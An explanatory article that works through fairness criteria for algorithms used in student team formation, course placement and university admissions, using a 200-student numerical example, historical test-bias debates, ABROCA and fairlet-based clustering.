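# Fairness Criteria in Algorithms for Student Grouping, Course Placement and Admissions

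## The three decisions and how an algorithm makes them

Schools and universities use algorithms to divide classes into project teams, to place students in courses of different levels, and to choose whom to admit. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns recorded information about students into one of these decisions. Some are produced by machine learning, where a computer works out the procedure from past data. Most are much simpler, such as a formula with a few weights, or a rule that sends everyone with a school grade average of 3.0 or better straight into college maths. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, take a similarly broad view of educational AI, arguing that data-driven systems without machine learning are prone to the same biases.

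Fairness researchers study how these procedures treat groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or disability for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Many studies also compare groups by family income. Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness, some of them incompatible, so no single test can settle whether a procedure is fair. The answer also depends largely on what the school is allocating.

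### What each decision hands out

A team assignment determines whom a student works with on a project and, where the team shares a mark, part of the student's grade. Layton, Loughry and colleagues (2010) point out in *Design and Validation of a Web-Based System for Assigning Members to Teams* that it is also one of the few influences on teamwork that an instructor directly controls. No student is refused a team, so the fairness questions concern who else is in it. A common worry is that a student will be isolated as the only member of their demographic group on a team, such as one woman among five men.

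Even when grouping students, an instructor cannot meet every goal. For example, a class of 120 students, 24 of them women, might be split into twenty teams of six. If no woman is to be the only one on her team, at most twelve teams can include women, so at least eight must be all men.

In course placement, American colleges send students they judge unready for college-level maths or English to remedial courses, which cost tuition but earn no credits towards a degree. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024) cites figures for 2011–12 showing that 68% of students at two-year colleges had taken a remedial course, as had 41% of first- and second-year students at four-year institutions. Schools make a similar decision when they choose who takes advanced maths. Students with access to advanced courses go on to college more often, according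 to the Education Commission of the States' *Expanding Advanced Course Auto-Enrollment in Texas and Washington*. That association alone does not prove that the courses are the cause.

In principle, a college can give the better course to every student who is ready for it. It can open another class if more students qualify, so promoting one student does not require demoting another. In practice, teachers and rooms are limited, and some placement rules are relative by design. For example, the Virginia Department of Education ranks each grade's results on the state maths test and gives school districts the score that marks off the top quarter, so whether a pupil reaches that score depends on how everyone else did.

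University admissions have a stricter limit. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for a first-year class of 7,000. A university makes more offers than it has seats because some applicants go elsewhere, but the class still fills up. "College admissions are zero-sum," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the 2023 Supreme Court opinion that restricted the use of race in admissions (quoted in Harvard Magazine's *After Affirmative Action*, 2023). Harvard's lawyers disputed the legal conclusion Roberts drew from this, but it is harder to dispute that each seat given to one applicant is unavailable to the others.

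Correcting an unfair pattern affects other students more in some of these decisions than in others. A college that discovers it has been sending capable students to remedial maths can move them up without moving anyone else, but a selective university that admits more applicants from one group has to admit fewer from the others.

### From past records to an assignment

The placement formulas that Bergman and colleagues built for seven community colleges in New York State show the usual steps. The researchers used each college's records of earlier students who had taken the placement test and gone straight into a college-level course. They agreed with college staff to predict whether a student would earn a C or better in that course. They then ran a regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best predict an outcome from known facts. It produced weights for the school grade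 average, the placement test and, where the college had the data, other facts such as the number of years since the student left school.

The system uses those weights to turn a new student's record into a number, called a score. A score can be a predicted chance of passing, as in New York, or just a test result. In an invented example, the predicted chance of passing is 0.2 times the grade average, plus 0.005 times the test score, minus 0.3. A student with an average of 3.0 and a test score of 60 gets 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6. A student with the same test score and an average of 2.5 gets 0.5.

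The cut point is the score at or above which a student is placed or admitted. With a cut point of 0.6, the student with the 3.0 average takes college maths and the other takes the remedial course. The regression does not determine the cut point. In New York, the researchers gave each college a spreadsheet of possible cut points, showing the share of students who would get into the college-level course at each one and the share of those who would probably pass, and faculty chose. In one illustrative spreadsheet, a cut point of 45% lets in 40% of students, and 60% of those are expected to pass. The expected pass rate is higher than the cut point because 45% is the minimum chance of passing for students who get in, and most of them have a better chance than that. In admissions there is less to choose. If a university ranked applicants by score alone, it would admit them from the top down until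 the class was full, and the cut point would be the score of the last applicant admitted.

Many colleges do not use a regression. According to *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment*, a report from the American social policy research organisation MDRC, nearly three-quarters of colleges now place students by multiple measures, typically a test plus something like school grades. MDRC reports that the New York colleges combined these measures with weighted formulas, while colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin wrote decision rules. A decision rule checks conditions in sequence. For example, it might place students with a grade average of at least 3.0 in the college-level course and check the test scores of the rest. With a decision band, colleges consider the other measures only for students whose test scores fall in a middle range, and place everyone else by test score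 alone.

*Designing Your MMA Placement System* (2022), a guide for colleges from the Center for the Analysis of Postsecondary Readiness (CAPR), advises that exemptions and decision rules will almost always beat more complicated systems on both cost and effectiveness. A fitted formula may be somewhat more precise, but a college has to prepare a lot of historical data to get one. Even the New York formulas had to stay simple, because the colleges' placement software accepted little beyond basic logical conditions. Rules of thumb also depend on past records, and CAPR tells colleges to check which school grades went with passing before they set a threshold. It notes that California and North Carolina settled on grade averages between 2.5 and 3.0 after extensive research.

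For grouping, the instructor defines a good set of teams and the software searches for one, usually without predicting any outcome. *Two-Stage Student Team Formation in Practice* (Sun, Deng and Papageorgiou, 2026) describes a procedure used to group 238 engineering students in a polymers course. It first joins students into twos and threes, mostly according to whom they asked to work with, and then pairs these units into teams. Each possible set of teams starts at 100 points and loses points for departures from the ideal: 20 for each team with a gender-isolated student, 5 for each member above or below the target of six, and further amounts for uneven average grades between teams. The program swaps units between teams, keeping every swap that raises the total and accepting some that lower it to avoid getting stuck early. Team-Maker, a web tool described by Layton and colleagues, also makes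 repeated changes, but it rates each team separately, using weights the instructor sets, and tries to raise the lowest rating.

A person can usually still intervene. A Team-Maker instructor can move students by hand, for example to separate two who work badly together. Some colleges treat a placement result as advice and let students choose their own course. At Virginia Tech, one staff member and one AI model score each application essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads the essay if the two scores differ by more than two points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) state that admissions staff alone make the final decisions. Gecker reports that the model learned from past essays and the scoring guide. It therefore estimates the score a reader would give, rather than how well the applicant would do at university.

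How far other universities go is unclear. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, to find out how widely colleges use AI in admissions. In its letter, the committee mentioned reports that some colleges use AI tools for final decisions or are considering it.

### How a group difference gets in

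None of these steps requires anyone to intend discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) splits the process into measurement, model learning and action, and uses college admissions to show how a difference between groups can enter at each stage.

Measurement is the collection of data, including the choice of outcome. Suppose an admissions formula rewards grades in Advanced Placement courses, the university-level courses that some American high schools offer. Applicants whose schools don't offer them are at a disadvantage, however able they are, and this most affects students in low-income districts. The outcome can also be biased. If teachers mark one group's work down, a formula that learns from those marks will predict lower marks for that group's next applicants. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a 2023 chapter for the OECD, worry most about this kind of error,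 because anyone checking the formula would compare its predictions with the same biased outcome.

Model learning turns the records into weights. If 950 of a college's 1,000 past students came straight from school and 50 were adults returning to study, the weights will suit the 950. School grades may be a good guide to an eighteen-year-old but a poor one to someone who left school fifteen years ago, so the college will misjudge a larger share of the adults, even though every record is accurate. A variable for years since leaving school, like the one in some of the New York formulas, may help, but only if the data include enough adults to estimate its weight.

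In the action stage, people decide what to do with the score. Kizilcec and Lee describe an admissions officer who distrusts the system and questions its predictions only when they clash with her expectations. If she expects applicants from some group to struggle, she will accept their low scores and second-guess their high ones. Letting people override scores is therefore a safeguard only if they do it evenly. Schools can also take a tool built for one purpose and use it for another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a school that grades participation using a model meant to help teachers notice disengaged students.

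Making a rule blind, meaning that it does not take the protected attribute as an input, does not always make it fair. The New York formulas were blind in this sense. Kizilcec and Lee point out that a model can in effect reconstruct an attribute such as race from several inputs that are each slightly related to it. The Advanced Placement formula above is blind to family income but still disadvantages poorer applicants. A blind rule can also be unsuitable for forming teams, since an instructor cannot prevent gender isolation without knowing the students' gender.

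### Mistakes, base rates and two kinds of gap

A placement or admission decision is correct if the college selects a student who goes on to succeed or turns down one who would have failed. It is a mistake if the college selects a student who then fails or turns down one who would have passed. Placement researchers call these mistakes "over-placing" and "under-placing". An over-placed student may fail a course, while an under-placed student pays for an unnecessary remedial one. Under-placing is harder to detect, because a failing grade goes on the record but nobody sees the grade a student would have earned in a course they never took.

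Much of the debate depends on the base rate, which is the share of a group that would succeed if given the place. If 60 of every 100 students from richer families would pass college maths, and 50 of every 100 from poorer families would, the base rates are 60% and 50%. Colleges can only estimate these rates, because they see results mainly for the students they admit. A group's base rate can also change with earlier schooling, the help that the course offers and how teachers grade.

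An access gap is a difference between groups in how often their members enter college maths or win admission. An outcome gap is a difference in how often they later pass or graduate, or in how much they earn. Concern about both gaps is much older than the algorithms. Kizilcec and Lee connect fairness in access with *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, and fairness in outcomes with the Coleman report of 1966, which made gaps in achievement a focus of American school reform.

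The gaps in access and pass rates can change independently. A college that places everyone in college maths has no access gap in that course, but one group may fail it far more often than another. A very strict cut point can let only a few students from one group into the course, all of whom pass.

Outcome figures also depend on which students are counted. Suppose a college places 40 of a group's 100 students in college maths and 30 of them pass. It then lowers the cut point and places 70, of whom 45 pass. The pass rate among placed students falls from 75% to 64%, but the number who earn the credit rises by half. Someone who looks only at the pass rate will think the change did harm.

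Team assignment leaves almost no access gap to measure, since every student gets a place. Fairness depends mostly on how students fare once they are in the team.

Madaio and colleagues argue that a system can perform equally well for every group and still reproduce the inequities of the schooling around it. For example, assigning students to a remedial course accurately and even-handedly does them no good if the course teaches them little. Outcome data such as credits and graduation rates can reveal that failure, but they can't show whether the ability a placement test measures was the right basis for sorting students.

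## The fairness criteria, worked through on 200 students

Most fairness criteria for placement and admissions compare a rate in one group with the same rate in another, so one example with round numbers is enough to show how they work. (Team assignment has its own criterion, balance, which concerns the mix of students within each team.)

Suppose 200 students want to take college maths, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. If all of them took the course, 60 from group A and 40 from group B would pass, so the base rates are 60% and 40%. The college doesn't know which students would pass, so it decides placement using only a score and a cut point. In both groups, this rule places 80% of the students who would pass and 20% of those who would fail into the course.

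The college places 48 of the 60 group A students who would pass and 8 of the 40 who would fail, for a total of 56. It places 32 of the 40 group B students who would pass and 12 of the 60 who would fail, for a total of 44. At the end of term, 86% of the placed students from group A have passed (48 of 56), compared with 73% from group B (32 of 44).

### Comparing rates

Demographic parity requires a college to select each group at the same rate, so that P(placed | A) = P(placed | B), where P(placed | A) is the chance that a student in group A gets a place. The rule fails this test because the two groups' rates are 56% and 44%.

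A school can check demographic parity by comparing the share of each group it places, without looking at grades. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to admissions and hiring, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. The usual objection is that a school can satisfy it while selecting carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. For example, the college could place the 50 strongest students from group A and 50 chosen by lottery from group B, of whom only about 20 would pass. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that something like this can happen unintentionally when a decision-maker has few past records for one group. They also object that demographic parity forbids even a perfect rule, which would place exactly the 60 students in group A and the 40 in group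 B who would pass.

Equal opportunity requires that students who would pass are placed at the same rate in each group: P(placed | would pass, A) = P(placed | would pass, B). Equalised odds adds the same condition for students who would fail. Statisticians call these two placement rates the true positive rate and the false positive rate. In the example they are 80% and 20% in both groups, so both criteria hold. Unwarranted disparity, a measure from research on placement, also compares students who are equally likely to pass.

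These two criteria require a college to be as good at spotting capable students in one group as in another. If an existing score doesn't meet them, Hardt and colleagues keep the score and set a separate cut point for each group. Equalised odds may also need a lottery for students whose scores fall between two cut points. The college has to know each student's group to do this, so the rule is no longer blind to group. It also has to estimate how many of the students it turned away would have passed, a difficulty researchers call the selective labels problem.

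Two groups can have equal error rates but different mixes of mistakes. The college under-places 12 students and over-places 8 in group A, and under-places 8 and over-places 12 in group B. *Treatment equality*, one of the measures that *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) compares, requires the ratio of under-placements to over-placements to be the same in each group. Here the ratios are far apart, at 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so the example fails this criterion.

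Predictive parity requires that placed students pass at the same rate in each group: P(pass | placed, A) = P(pass | placed, B). This rate is called positive predictive value, or PPV. A school can calculate it from its own grade records, and it matters to teachers because they see the students who were placed. The example fails this criterion too, with a PPV of 86% in group A and 73% in group B. The college wrongly places 20% of the students who would fail in each group, but there are 60 such students in group B and 40 in group A, so a larger share of group B's places goes to students who fail.

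### Placing 50 from each group

Now suppose the college wants demographic parity. It raises the cut point for group A and lowers it for group B until each group has 50 places. Six students from group A lose their places, and six from group B gain places. Suppose four of the six from group A would have passed, and three of the six from group B would pass. Then 44 of the 50 students placed from group A would pass, and 35 of the 50 from group B would.

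The true positive rate falls from 80% to 73% in group A (44 of 60) and rises from 80% to 88% in group B (35 of 40). The false positive rate falls from 20% to 15% in group A (6 of 40) and rises from 20% to 25% in group B (15 of 60). A capable student now has a better chance of a place in group B than in group A, so neither equal opportunity nor equalised odds holds any longer. The gap in pass rates also widens, from 13 percentage points to 18.

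The change reduces the number of students who pass only slightly, from 80 to 79. That result depends on what I assumed about the twelve students near the cut points. The same change would reduce passes more at a college whose score predicted passing more accurately.

### Calibration

The criteria so far apply to the decision, while calibration applies to the score. It requires students with the same score to pass at the same rate whatever their group: P(pass | score s, A) = P(pass | score s, B) for every score s. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version in which the rate must also equal the score, so that 60% of the students with a score of 0.6 pass in each group. They argue that without calibration, staff have an incentive to treat two students with the same score differently because of their groups.

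A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. For example, every placed student might have a score of either 0.9 or 0.6, with both scores accurate for both groups. If group A has 40 students at 0.9 and 10 at 0.6, then 42 of the 50 pass, or 84%. If group B has 10 at 0.9 and 40 at 0.6, then 33 of the 50 pass, or 66%. The pass rates differ because group A's placed students are, on average, further above the cut point.

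### Why a college cannot satisfy them all

Chouldechova found an identity that ties these rates together. It comes from counting the students who are placed and then fail in two ways.

Let p be a group's base rate and n its size. The group has (1 − p) × n students who would fail, and the college places a share of them equal to the false positive rate. The group also has p × n students who would pass, and the college places a share of them equal to the true positive rate. Among placed students, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV failures for every pass. Multiplying the number of placed students who pass by that ratio therefore gives the number who fail, and dividing by (1 − p) × n gives

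false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate.

For group A in the original example, p / (1 − p) is 60/40, or 1.5, and the ratio of failures to passes is 8/48, or 1/6. The product is 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2, as expected. For group B, it is 40/60 × 12/32 × 0.8, which is also 0.2.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the only thing left to differ on the right-hand side is p / (1 − p). Whenever the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. Suppose the college insisted on a pass rate of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. It would place 48 students who pass and 12 who fail from group A, and 32 who pass and 8 who fail from group B. The false positive rates would be 30% and 13%. (To manage this, the college would need a score that worked better for group B than the original one did.)

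The table gives group A's figure first. Its last column shows a perfect rule.

| Rate | Criterion | Original rule | 50 from each group | Equal pass rates | Perfect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed, among all students | Demographic parity | 56% / 44% | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Placed, among those who would pass | Equal opportunity | 80% / 80% | 73% / 88% | 80% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
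| Placed, among those who would fail | Equalised odds, with the row above | 20% / 20% | 15% / 25% | 30% / 13% | 0% / 0% |
| Pass, among those placed | Predictive parity | 86% / 73% | 88% / 70% | 80% / 80% | 100% / 100% |

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had shown that its error rates were worse for Black defendants, and the developer replied that it satisfied predictive parity. With reoffending rates of 51% and 39% in the two groups, both findings could be true, and some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable. The same arithmetic applies to schools, but the errors have different consequences. In court, a false positive is a person wrongly labelled high-risk, whereas in a college it is a student who gets a chance and fails. The college student with the stronger complaint is usually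 the false negative, a capable student who was turned away.

A calibrated score with a single cut point can still produce unequal error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which the score is calibrated by construction. At a cut point of 0.50, the PPVs are close, at 73.1% for the first group and 68.5% for the second, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. In the first group, the rule misses 28.2% of people who would succeed, compared with 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut point to 0.30 nearly equalises both error rates, but by Chouldechova's identity, that group's PPV drops to about 54%.

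A college can also reach equal error rates by judging one group more carelessly. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that making predictions less accurate for one group can, in some circumstances, lower its false positive rate.

The conflict disappears in two cases. If the base rates are equal, p / (1 − p) is the same for both groups, so equal PPVs and true positive rates imply equal false positive rates. If prediction is perfect, no placed student fails, and the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate. With perfect prediction, the college still places 60 students from one group and 40 from the other, so demographic parity fails.

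Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated, students who would pass have the same average score in each group, and so do students who would fail. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even approximate versions of the conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

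### The same argument over tests

American researchers debated many of the same questions half a century ago, about admissions and employment tests. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which people asked whether standardised tests violated it.

In the report *Test Bias* (1966), T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service, a major American test publisher, called a test biased for a group if predictions from it were consistently too high or too low for that group's members. For example, if one regression line for all students predicts a college grade average of 2.8 from a certain test score, but Black students with that score go on to average 3.1, the test underpredicts their grades and is biased by her definition. Cleary compared the SAT, the main American admissions test, with grades at three racially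 integrated colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT tended to overpredict Black students' grades. Her criterion, which reached a wider audience in a 1968 journal article of the same name, is close to calibration in that the same score should mean the same expected result for every group.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could meet this standard and still shut out too many members of the lower-scoring group. He proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. In the 200-student example, the original rule places 56 students from group A, where 60 would pass, a ratio of 0.93, and 44 from group B, where 40 would pass, a ratio of 1.10. Because the ratios differ, the rule fails Thorndike's criterion. The rule with equal pass rates satisfies it, since it places 60 students from group A and 40 from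 group B. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no modern fairness criterion that matches his.

They did find matches for most of the other criteria. In 1973 Nancy Cole defined a fair selection as one with equal true positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues called equal opportunity in 2016. Linn described predictive parity the same year as Cole, without recommending it. Petersen and Novick described equalised odds in a 1976 paper.

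The incompatibility was also known by 1971, when Darlington rewrote the competing definitions as correlations. Suppose college grades have a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. The correlation between test scores and group membership should then be 0.4 under Cleary's criterion (0.2 / 0.5), 0.2 under Thorndike's, 0.1 under one resembling equalised odds (0.2 × 0.5), and zero under one resembling demographic parity. The first three agree only if the test predicts grades perfectly or if group membership and grades are unrelated. They disagree more when the test is weaker, because Cleary's criterion then permits a larger difference between groups and the one resembling equalised odds permits a smaller one.

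Research on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. Several of the researchers had concluded that choosing between them was a question of values, which statistics could not settle. Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of work had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

### ABROCA

Most of these criteria depend on the cut point, and researchers testing a prediction model often don't know which one a school will use. Many education researchers therefore use ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area), which Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) introduced in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*.

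An ROC curve shows how well a score separates students who would pass from those who would fail. It plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis as the cut point falls. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the cut point is so high that nobody gets in, and ends at the top right, where everybody does. A good score's curve rises steeply at first, because lowering the cut point lets in many students who would pass and few who would fail. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen student who would pass has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who would fail. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

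To calculate ABROCA, draw a separate curve for each group and measure the area between them:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(t) − ROC_B(t)| dt,

where t is the false positive rate and ROC(t) is the true positive rate at that point. The absolute value matters when the curves cross. Say group A's curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%, and group B's lines meet at 5% and 65%. Both AUCs are 0.80, so comparing them shows no difference. ABROCA is about 0.08. With a strict cut point the score works better for group B, and with a lenient one it works better for group A.

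A low ABROCA means the score ranks students about equally well within each group. It doesn't measure how many students from each group get in. If the two groups in the 200-student example had identical ROC curves, ABROCA would be zero, and the college would still place 56 students from one group and 44 from the other. ABROCA also doesn't show which group is worse off.

Gardner and colleagues measured ABROCA for five models that predicted dropout from 44 free online courses with more than four million learners. They inferred learners' gender from their names. Average ABROCA between men and women ranged from 0.018 to 0.035 across the models. The model with the lowest value had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. The most accurate model, with an AUC of 0.72, had the second-lowest ABROCA, so the researchers saw no strict trade-off between accuracy and this kind of fairness. In admissions,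 *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (2024) uses ABROCA to compare prediction models with Denmark's existing system by sex, immigrant background and socio-economic status.

Small samples inflate ABROCA because random variation can push the two curves apart but can't make the area between them negative. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) reports simulations of groups with no true difference, in which the median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases and 0.03 with 1,000. My crossing curves would be indistinguishable from chance in a study of 100 students.

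Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposes shuffling the group labels many times, recalculating ABROCA each time, and counting how often the shuffled value exceeds the real one. With 1,000 students, the test reliably detects only differences in AUC of 0.1 or more, and it is much weaker if one group is small. Many published findings that a student model is fair may therefore come from samples too small to reveal unfairness. Some newer work addresses this problem. For example, *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track what students know, reports a shuffling test with every ABROCA value and corrects for having run 44 comparisons.

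### Treating similar students alike

A college can satisfy any of these group criteria and still treat two near-identical students very differently. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed individual fairness to prevent this. The definition needs a distance d(x, y) between any two students x and y, from 0 for students who are alike in the respects that matter to 1 for students who are entirely different. Two students' chances of a place can differ by no more than the distance between them. If two students are 0.1 apart and one has an 80% chance of a place, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%.

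An ordinary cut point breaks this rule. With a cut point of 0.60, a student who scores 0.60 is certain to get a place and one who scores 0.59 has no chance. The rule allows this only if the distance between the two students is 1. A college could comply by running a lottery near the cut point, with the odds rising gradually, say from zero at a score of 0.50 to certainty at 0.70. Giving every student the same chance also complies, so Dwork and colleagues have the college choose the most useful admissions policy that meets the rule.

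The criterion is hard to apply because someone has to decide how far apart two applicants are when one has better grades and the other went to a worse school. Whether it captures merit depends on what goes into that distance measure. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the measure or a civil rights organisation propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They note that admissions offices already adjust such measures when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged applicants. Kizilcec and Lee give the difficulty of measuring similarity as a reason most fairness definitions used in practice apply to groups.

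If two groups are far apart on the chosen measure, individual fairness does not produce demographic parity. For a school that wants both, Dwork and colleagues describe "fair affirmative action", which imposes equal selection rates and then treats similar students as similarly as those rates allow.

### Counterfactual fairness

Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that very different causes can produce identical figures, which limits any criterion that uses only groups, scores, decisions and outcomes. A gap in test scores might come from unequal schooling or from badly written questions, and the rates would be the same.

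*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) therefore starts from a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a student affects the others. A prediction is counterfactually fair if its probabilities would be the same had the student belonged to another group, with the student's underlying background factors held fixed. If race affects school grades, changing a student's race in the model changes the grades as well as the recorded race, so a blind rule that uses those grades can be counterfactually unfair.

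Their example predicts first-year law school grades using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They assume that race, sex and an unobserved quantity they call knowledge all affect a student's earlier grades, LSAT score (the law school entrance exam) and first-year grades. They also assume that knowledge is independent of race and sex. To test a prediction, they estimate a student's knowledge from the record, change the student's race in the equations, and recalculate the grades and LSAT score. If the prediction changes, it is unfair by this definition.

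One way to build a fair prediction is to use only a student's estimated knowledge. Another is to predict the student's grades and LSAT score from race and sex, then use only the differences between the actual and predicted values. A student whose grade average is 0.3 above the predicted average gets credit for the 0.3, however high or low the average is. In effect, the school compares each applicant with others of the same race and sex.

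Kusner and colleagues found a modest loss of accuracy. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.918 with the differences and 0.929 with estimated knowledge. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) found a compromise on the same survey that roughly halved the effect of the protected attribute on predictions with almost no loss of accuracy. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applied a different definition of the counterfactual to the law school data and found that it could lead to a different choice of model.

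Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, extended the tests to other students. Besides the law school survey, they used records from a social science module at Britain's Open University, where the protected attribute was disability, and from maths and Portuguese classes in two Portuguese secondary schools, where it was gender. Nobody had published causal models for these other datasets, so they estimated them with an algorithm. They then removed the protected attribute and everything it affected according to the estimated model.

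The groups' predictions moved much closer together in most cases. On one measure of the distance between them, the causal method reduced the gap in maths from 0.73 to 0.12, while leaving out gender alone had no effect (0.74). For the Open University, leaving out disability reduced the gap from 0.07 to 0.03, and the causal method added almost nothing. But this measure compares whole groups, whose predictions can match overall even if individual students' predictions still depend on their gender.

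Accuracy fell most in the Portuguese schools. With linear regression, the typical error in predicting final maths grades, which run from 0 to 20, rose from 2.0 to 4.2. Kim and Kim infer that performance depends heavily on gender. I think a simpler explanation is that they dropped the grades from the first two periods, which are obvious predictors of the final grade. They did so because their estimated model has gender affecting study time, and study time affecting the first-period grade. Leaving out gender alone did not reduce accuracy.

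The result depends on whether those arrows represent real effects. The algorithm assumes that every relationship is linear, and Kim and Kim ignored any link weaker than 0.1. The link from disability to earlier education, at −0.14, was only slightly stronger than that. The algorithm also found a faint effect of gender on age among Open University students, which makes sense only as a pattern in who enrols. More data would not fully settle such questions. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same observations, even when researchers can run experiments on every variable. A school that adopts counterfactual fairness therefore has to decide whether to treat a girl's earlier maths grade as evidence of her ability or as an effect of her gender.

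## How grouping algorithms balance teams by gender and race

Most researchers who design fair grouping algorithms try to spread women or minority students evenly across teams. The tools that instructors use often follow a different rule, which is never to put just one woman or minority student on a team. An instructor can't follow both rules in a class with few women, because spreading them evenly would leave some as the only woman on their team.

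Researchers use a measure called balance to describe how evenly women and men are spread across teams. For a team of w women and m men, balance is the smaller of w/m and m/w, so it is 1 when the numbers are equal and 0 when one gender is missing. The balance of a set of teams is that of its least balanced team. The formula works for any attribute with two categories, though most studies use gender.

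### Thirty students, six of them women

Suppose an instructor divides 6 women and 24 men into six teams of five. Putting one woman on each team gives every team a balance of 1/4. No arrangement can do better, because the least balanced team can't have a higher balance than the whole class, which has a balance of 6/24. But this arrangement makes every woman the only one on her team.

To avoid isolating any of the women, the instructor could put two in each of three teams and none in the other three. The mixed teams have a balance of 2/3, but the all-male teams have a balance of 0, so the whole set scores 0. Any other way of avoiding isolation, such as two teams with three women each, also leaves some teams all male. The two aims are compatible only if the class has at least two women per team, which here would take 12 women. Random assignment would leave an average of 2.7 of the six women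 as the only woman on their team.

A score of 0 also doesn't show how many women are isolated. A set with one all-male team, one team with two women and four teams with one woman each scores 0 and isolates four women. The arrangement that isolates nobody also scores 0, so an instructor who cares about isolation has to count isolated students separately.

### Building groups from fairlets

Chierichetti and colleagues proposed this measure in 2017, with an algorithm that guarantees a chosen level of it. The algorithm first divides people into fairlets, small sets that each meet the required balance, and then merges the fairlets into larger groups. If the required balance is 1/4, each fairlet in the class of 30 has one woman and four men.

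Merging fairlets can't push the balance below the required level. Every fairlet has at least one woman for every four men and at least one man for every four women, so any combination of them does too. For teams of five, each fairlet is already a full team, and every woman is the only one on her team. For three tutorial groups of ten, the algorithm would merge the fairlets in pairs, giving each group two women and eight men. The balance would still be 0.25, but no woman would be the only one in her group.

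*Fair-Capacitated Clustering* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds a limit on group size, because ordinary methods of clustering students with similar records can produce one huge cluster and several tiny ones. It offers two ways to combine fairlets into clusters. The hierarchical method repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that fit within the limit together, until the desired number remains. The k-medoids method chooses some fairlets as centres and fills one cluster at a time with the closest fairlets that fit. This is a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. The algorithm then tries other centres and keeps any change that reduces the total distance between students and their centres.

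They tested both methods on five sets of student records: 395 pupils in maths classes and 649 in Portuguese classes at two Portuguese schools, 3,404 American pupils who took the international PISA test, and 4,000 students each from the Open University and the online platform edX. They required a balance of at least 0.5, meaning at least one girl for every two boys and at least one boy for every two girls. They compared the methods with ordinary k-medoids, which ignores gender and group size, and with two earlier fairlet methods that don't limit group size.

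The new methods kept clusters within the size limits and generally produced tighter clusters than the earlier fairlet methods. Their clusters were usually looser than those from ordinary k-medoids, but the paper plots the difference without stating it in numbers. On the Open University and edX data they achieved a perfect balance of 1, which was made easier by each sample having 2,000 women and 2,000 men. No dataset resembled an engineering class, since the most uneven had 266 boys and 383 girls. A minimum balance of 0.5 would be impossible in the class of 30.

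It is also unclear whether a higher clustering cost, which means that students within a group are less similar, is bad for students. Le Quy and colleagues justify balance by citing evidence that students may learn better in diverse groups, but their algorithm otherwise makes the students in each group as similar as it can. An instructor who wants mixed abilities would prefer a higher clustering cost. The clusters were also large. On the maths data, one version of the algorithm had the best balance with fewer than ten clusters, so each had more than 40 pupils on average.

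In *A review of clustering models in educational data science towards fairness-aware learning*, Le Quy, Friege and Ntoutsi (2023) surveyed 133 publications from 2017 to mid-2022 on clustering student data and noted that few studies had considered fairness.

### Letting students choose topics

Many instructors group students by project topic, and students care which topic they get. *Multiple Fairness and Cardinality constraints for Students-Topics Grouping Problem* (Le Quy, Friege and Ntoutsi, 2022) tries to handle topic preferences, group sizes and gender balance together.

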